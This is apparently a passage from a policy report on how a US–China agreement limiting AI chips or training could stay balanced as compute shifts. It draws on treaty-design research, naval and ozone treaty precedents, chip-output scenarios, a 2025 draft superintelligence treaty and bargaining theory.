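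Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes its frozen level. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts on schedule. If only getting there first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and its shrinking catch-up time would not end the agreement. The leader could cheat too, and Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the date can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

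The benefit of the pause also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a compliant 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

Some results are more robust. Doubling the length of the AI takeoff barely changes the dates, and in every version that starts with a response window, the window shrinks over time. For the US and China, the most important input is probably the share of China's progress that comes from copying. Assuming a 12-month catch-up time, Gan's simpler constant-speed calculation gives a share of 94 percent if the American lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. With better evidence on this share, the US could estimate more accurately how much time its chip lead gives it to respond to cheating.

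## Treaty terms that adjust to a changing balance

Gan's pause ends early because its terms stay fixed while compute grows. Governments know that conditions change after they sign, and most treaties give them some way to revise, suspend or leave the deal. A bargain over chips and minerals could include the same provisions, but whether they kept it balanced would depend on who controlled the changes.

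### How often treaties allow for change

The best evidence on how governments draft treaties comes from *The Continent of International Law* (2009), in which the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. The series then held more than 50,000 agreements. Koremenos listed those on economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order, and dropped any that did not commit at least two states to something observable, which left 145. At least two trained coders separately answered more than 500 questions about each text and disagreed on about 4 percent of them. People other than these coders judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve.

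In 66 percent of the agreements, governments faced uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning they could not tell how later events would change the deal's value to them. In 27 percent, they had an incentive to cheat. Governments would face both problems in a deal on chips.

Most sampled agreements expire on a set date. The share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's later book. Another chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), covers the other ways out:

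| Clause | What it allows | Share of sampled agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | The agreement lapses unless the parties renew it | More than half |
| Withdrawal clause | A party leaves for good, usually after giving notice | 70% |
| Escape clause | A party suspends some obligations for a time but stays in | 19% |
| None of these | | About 6% |

Governments have to write these exits in, because international law presumes that a state can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause. An earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), used a formal model to predict that governments would choose a fixed duration more often when the future was uncertain and they disliked risk, and less often when a fixed duration was costly. Its sample of treaties supported all of these predictions.

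Fixed durations also seem to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without them took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's 1998 argument that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Some of the difference may arise because governments save permanent treaties for harder subjects.

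Security agreements are less flexible. Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a study of 142 sampled treaties in which 60 percent had exit clauses, but more than half of the security agreements had none. A chips-for-minerals deal would be partly an economic agreement and partly a security one, so negotiators could not simply copy the usual practice for either.

Most exit clauses require six or twelve months' notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more willing to sign environmental treaties with fairly long notice periods. Easy exit makes a treaty safer to join, but it also makes the other members less reliable.

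These studies count the clauses that governments write, but they don't show that the clauses keep a deal balanced or that deals with more of them last longer. They also leave out informal bargains, so they probably don't cover deals like the Busan truce.

### The naval escalator clause

An *escalator clause* lets a party raise its own limit when a particular event happens, without renegotiating the treaty. The best-known example is in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. France and Italy refused the limits on smaller warships that the US, Britain and Japan accepted, and Britain had to consider the French and Italian fleets as well as the American and Japanese ones.

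Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty let Britain, the US or Japan exceed its tonnage limits if it judged that an outsider's shipbuilding had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much tonnage it would add and why, and they could then raise their own limits in proportion. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. This allowed the US, which had the same destroyer limit, to keep about 40,000 more tons too, and Japan, whose limit was 70 percent as large, to keep about 28,000.

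The clause allowed Britain to sign without waiting for France and Italy. In return, the three countries accepted limits that any outsider could push up. Each country also judged its own security needs, so the others could not dispute an increase.

The same weakness was clearer in the second London treaty, which Britain, the US and France signed in 1936. It also had escalator clauses, but Japan had left the talks and would not disclose what battleships it was building. In 1938 the three countries raised their limit from 35,000 tons per battleship to 45,000, while Japan was building ships of about 64,000 tons.

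Article 21 also kept the same ratio among the three members, and that ratio was Japan's main complaint. An escalator of this kind would suit a US–China chip deal if the worry were, for example, a large new buildup in the Gulf, but it would not address Huawei catching up with Nvidia.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs. They expected the science to change, so they allowed themselves to adjust the required cuts without signing a new treaty.

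Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Any party can then propose an *adjustment*, a change to the size or date of a cut, at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notification, and no legislature has to ratify it. Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

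The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phaseout by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

In exchange for this speed, governments gave up their right to refuse a tighter limit unless they left the treaty. They also argued over the voting rule, which at first required a two-thirds majority that included countries using at least half of the chemicals. This gave the largest users a strong bargaining position. In 1990 the parties changed the rule to require separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. Rich countries also set up a fund that has since spent billions of dollars helping poorer ones comply.

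The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure suited a problem in which most governments wanted to move in the same direction, especially once companies had found substitutes for CFCs. An adjustment to a chip limit would usually help one country and hurt the other, and a two-thirds vote between two countries would give each a veto. The US and China could still borrow the regular expert measurements and the ability to change a number without ratification. But the US Senate, which insisted on equal missile ceilings after SALT I, might not give up its say over chip ceilings.

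### Review conferences

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 (NPT), under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, uses a gentler method: its members meet every five years to review how it is working. They have never amended the text, but in 1995 they extended the treaty's original 25-year term indefinitely.

The conferences give members a regular chance to complain without threatening to leave. But they work by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons also lost the ability to bargain over whether the treaty continues, which was their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

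Members also review the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 every five years. They have used these reviews to add voluntary exchanges of information, but in 2001 the US rejected a plan for binding inspections, and the treaty continued without them.

A review conference is therefore a poor way to change who gets what. A five-year interval between conferences would also be too long for compute, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to quadruple in two years.

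### Three ways to limit compute

Suppose the US and China had agreed in 2026 to fix their yearly output of AI chips at that year's estimated ratio, about 25 American H100-equivalents for every Chinese one. The table applies this rule and several alternatives to the estimates for Nvidia and Huawei, which stand in for the two countries. It uses the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei in 2030 and keeps American output at its 2028 level.

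| Millions of H100-equivalents a year | US, 2028 | China, 2028 | US, 2030 | China, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output with no deal | 100 | 1 | 100 | 15 |
| Limit if China may make 1/25 of US output | None | 4 | None | 4 |
| Limit if both freeze at 2026 output | 23 | 0.9 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Limit if both may grow 50% a year | 52 | 2 | 116 | 4.5 |
| Limit if both may double every year | 92 | 3.5 | 368 | 14 |

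The ratio would not constrain China in 2028, when Huawei would be making only a quarter of what the deal allows. In 2030 China's limit would still be 4 million, but Huawei could make 12 to 18 million, or three to four and a half times as many. If Huawei's output grew at a steady rate after 2028, it would reach the limit around the end of 2029, and China would then want to leave the deal. Even if American output doubled to 200 million by 2030, raising China's limit to 8 million, Huawei could still make at least one and a half times that.

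A limit tied to American output would also change for reasons unrelated to China. If a shortage of power or investment cut American output to 75 million, China's limit would fall to 3 million.

If the ratio applied in both directions, the US could make no more than 25 times China's output, and it would want to leave the treaty first. If Chinese memory factories expanded so slowly that Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, American companies could make only 25 million, a quarter of what they otherwise would.

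The effect of a ratio also depends on the unit used to measure output. A 25-to-1 ratio would limit China to 4 percent of American output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic, but 3.2 percent measured by memory bandwidth. Under a limit on bandwidth, China would be close to its ceiling two years earlier.

A freeze at 2026 output would hurt the US immediately. The US would give up 77 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while China would give up about 0.1 million. By 2030 China would be giving up around 14 million and would have its own reason to leave. The freeze would cut the American lead from 100 to 1 to about 25 to 1 in 2028, but in 2030 it would keep the lead at 25 to 1 when it would otherwise have fallen to about 7 to 1. If the US cared mainly about this ratio, it would want to quit in 2028 and stay in 2030, and China would want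 the opposite. If the US cared about the absolute gap, it would want to quit in both years. These figures leave out the benefit of a slower and safer race, which would be the reason for signing a freeze.

If a treaty let both countries raise output by 50 percent a year, the US would stay below the output it would otherwise expect until about 2030, and China would reach its limit in 2029, so for a while both would want to leave. A treaty that let both double their output every year would give neither much reason to quit, but it would restrain almost nothing.

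The ratio would serve China well throughout if its memory factories fell short and Huawei made only 3 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Negotiators in 2026 could not know whether this would happen. They would have a much better idea in 2029, which is a good reason to hold a review that year, but also why each side would fear one.

### The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set the same limits for every country rather than ratios between them. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone could do smaller runs freely.

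Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hardly break the limit with unmonitored chips.

Limits on training hold up better than limits on chips when chip supply shifts, because a country that makes 15 million H100-equivalents a year has the same ceiling as one that makes 100 million. Better software is a greater threat to training limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, by the first review conference, three years after the treaty took effect, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had required 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start.

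The draft responds by banning most research on better training methods and by letting the head of a technical body tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. An emergency change expires after 30 days unless both the US and China approve it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

The draft treaty allows a limit on yearly chip production but doesn't require one, and the US and China would also have to agree before it could be imposed. In the worked example, the US would have the most reason to refuse a limit until about 2028, and China would afterward. If the two governments wanted a limit, they would do better to put it in the original text.

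China might find the draft's terms on chip quality harder to accept. They restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to make them, which would roughly fix the gap between Nvidia and Huawei at its size at signing. Epoch AI expects that gap to more than double in 2027, so signing a year later would lock China further behind. Both countries would also have to approve any transfer of chipmaking machines, so the US could keep withholding them. The draft's stated reason is that a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then quit.

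The institute lists the loss of the American technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks. The treaty's limits on training would make that lead much less useful for building new models, but countries could still run existing models on as many monitored chips as they had. China would remain at a commercial disadvantage as long as the restrictions on chip research lasted.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, as with many treaties, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. According to the draft's commentary, this goes further than the withdrawal terms in past treaties. A country that left would remain subject to "Protective Actions," which could include sabotage or military strikes on its data centers.

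These terms might keep a small country in the treaty. They would work much less well on China, especially as its chip industry grew. Today, the US and its allies could respond to a Chinese withdrawal by cutting off memory, machine parts and rented chips. If Huawei were making 15 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese parts, that threat would be much weaker, and the remaining threat would be to attack a nuclear power. The draft mentions stronger devices, including remote switches that would let each country shut off the other's clusters and chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licenses, but China would have to build these into its own chips.

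A shift in chip supply toward China would also make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because several sites can now share one training run. They think export controls make tracking easier by reducing the number of governments whose cooperation is needed. If more of the world's chips came from SMIC and CXMT, inspectors would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

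Scher and Thiergart add that the US may not need a treaty, at least in the short term, if export controls and good security preserve its lead. The US might therefore start to want a treaty just as AI chips became harder to track.

Other proposals deal with the shift more directly. Plan A lets China's share of the world's compute grow while the American share shrinks. That gives China a reason to stay in the deal, but it leaves the US less time to respond to cheating. The AI Frontiers proposal works more like an escalator clause, tying chip exports to what China can make itself.

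### The reply from bargaining theory

A clause that adjusts a treaty's terms to the balance of power also lets the stronger side reopen them. The declining side wants a deal to keep some of what it has now, and it would lose that under a deal that adjusted fully to the new balance.

In the earlier example from Powell's model, the declining player needs about 0.504 of every pie to prefer a lasting peace to fighting now, but once power has shifted, the rising player can hold it to 0.36. A review clause would give the rising player an occasion to ask for the difference, about 0.144 of a pie in every period.

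A formula written in advance could leave the declining player with its 0.504, but the rising player would keep to it only if it would lose more than 0.144 of a pie per period by breaking it. If the declining player received the whole first pie, it would need only about 0.449 of each later one, and the rising player's gain from breaking the formula would fall to about 0.089. For the US, this would mean getting something durable at signing, such as Chinese technology for processing rare earths, and accepting weaker guarantees later.

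Helfer describes the same difficulty in legal terms. If states can easily leave or suspend a treaty, they will do so, or threaten to, when it becomes inconvenient, and the others will put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, governments may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break the rules when complying becomes more burdensome.

Supporters of flexible terms can answer that a rising country will not keep old terms forever just because the treaty is rigid. Japan left the naval treaties when the other powers refused to change the ratio. An orderly review, with agreed data and a year's notice, may be better than a sudden exit. Koremenos argues similarly that detailed conditions, such as requiring approval to use an escape clause, let governments adjust without giving them an excuse to cheat.

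The trigger for raising a limit affects each country's incentive to build. Under the London treaty, limits rose in response to what outsiders built, so no member could earn a higher limit by building more itself. If China's chip limit rose with its memory capacity, every new production line at CXMT would earn China a larger allowance, and the clause would speed up the shift it was meant to accommodate. A schedule fixed in advance would avoid this, but it would raise China's limit even if its factories failed.

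A short-term deal leaves the same problem for the renewal. The US would still have a large lead in chip production if the deal ran out in 2028, but most of that lead might be gone by 2030. If the US government trusted China to keep its promises, it should want a term well past 2030, because the deal would then protect the US while its lead shrank. If it didn't, it should want the deal to end in 2028, and China would have good reason to hold out for 2030.
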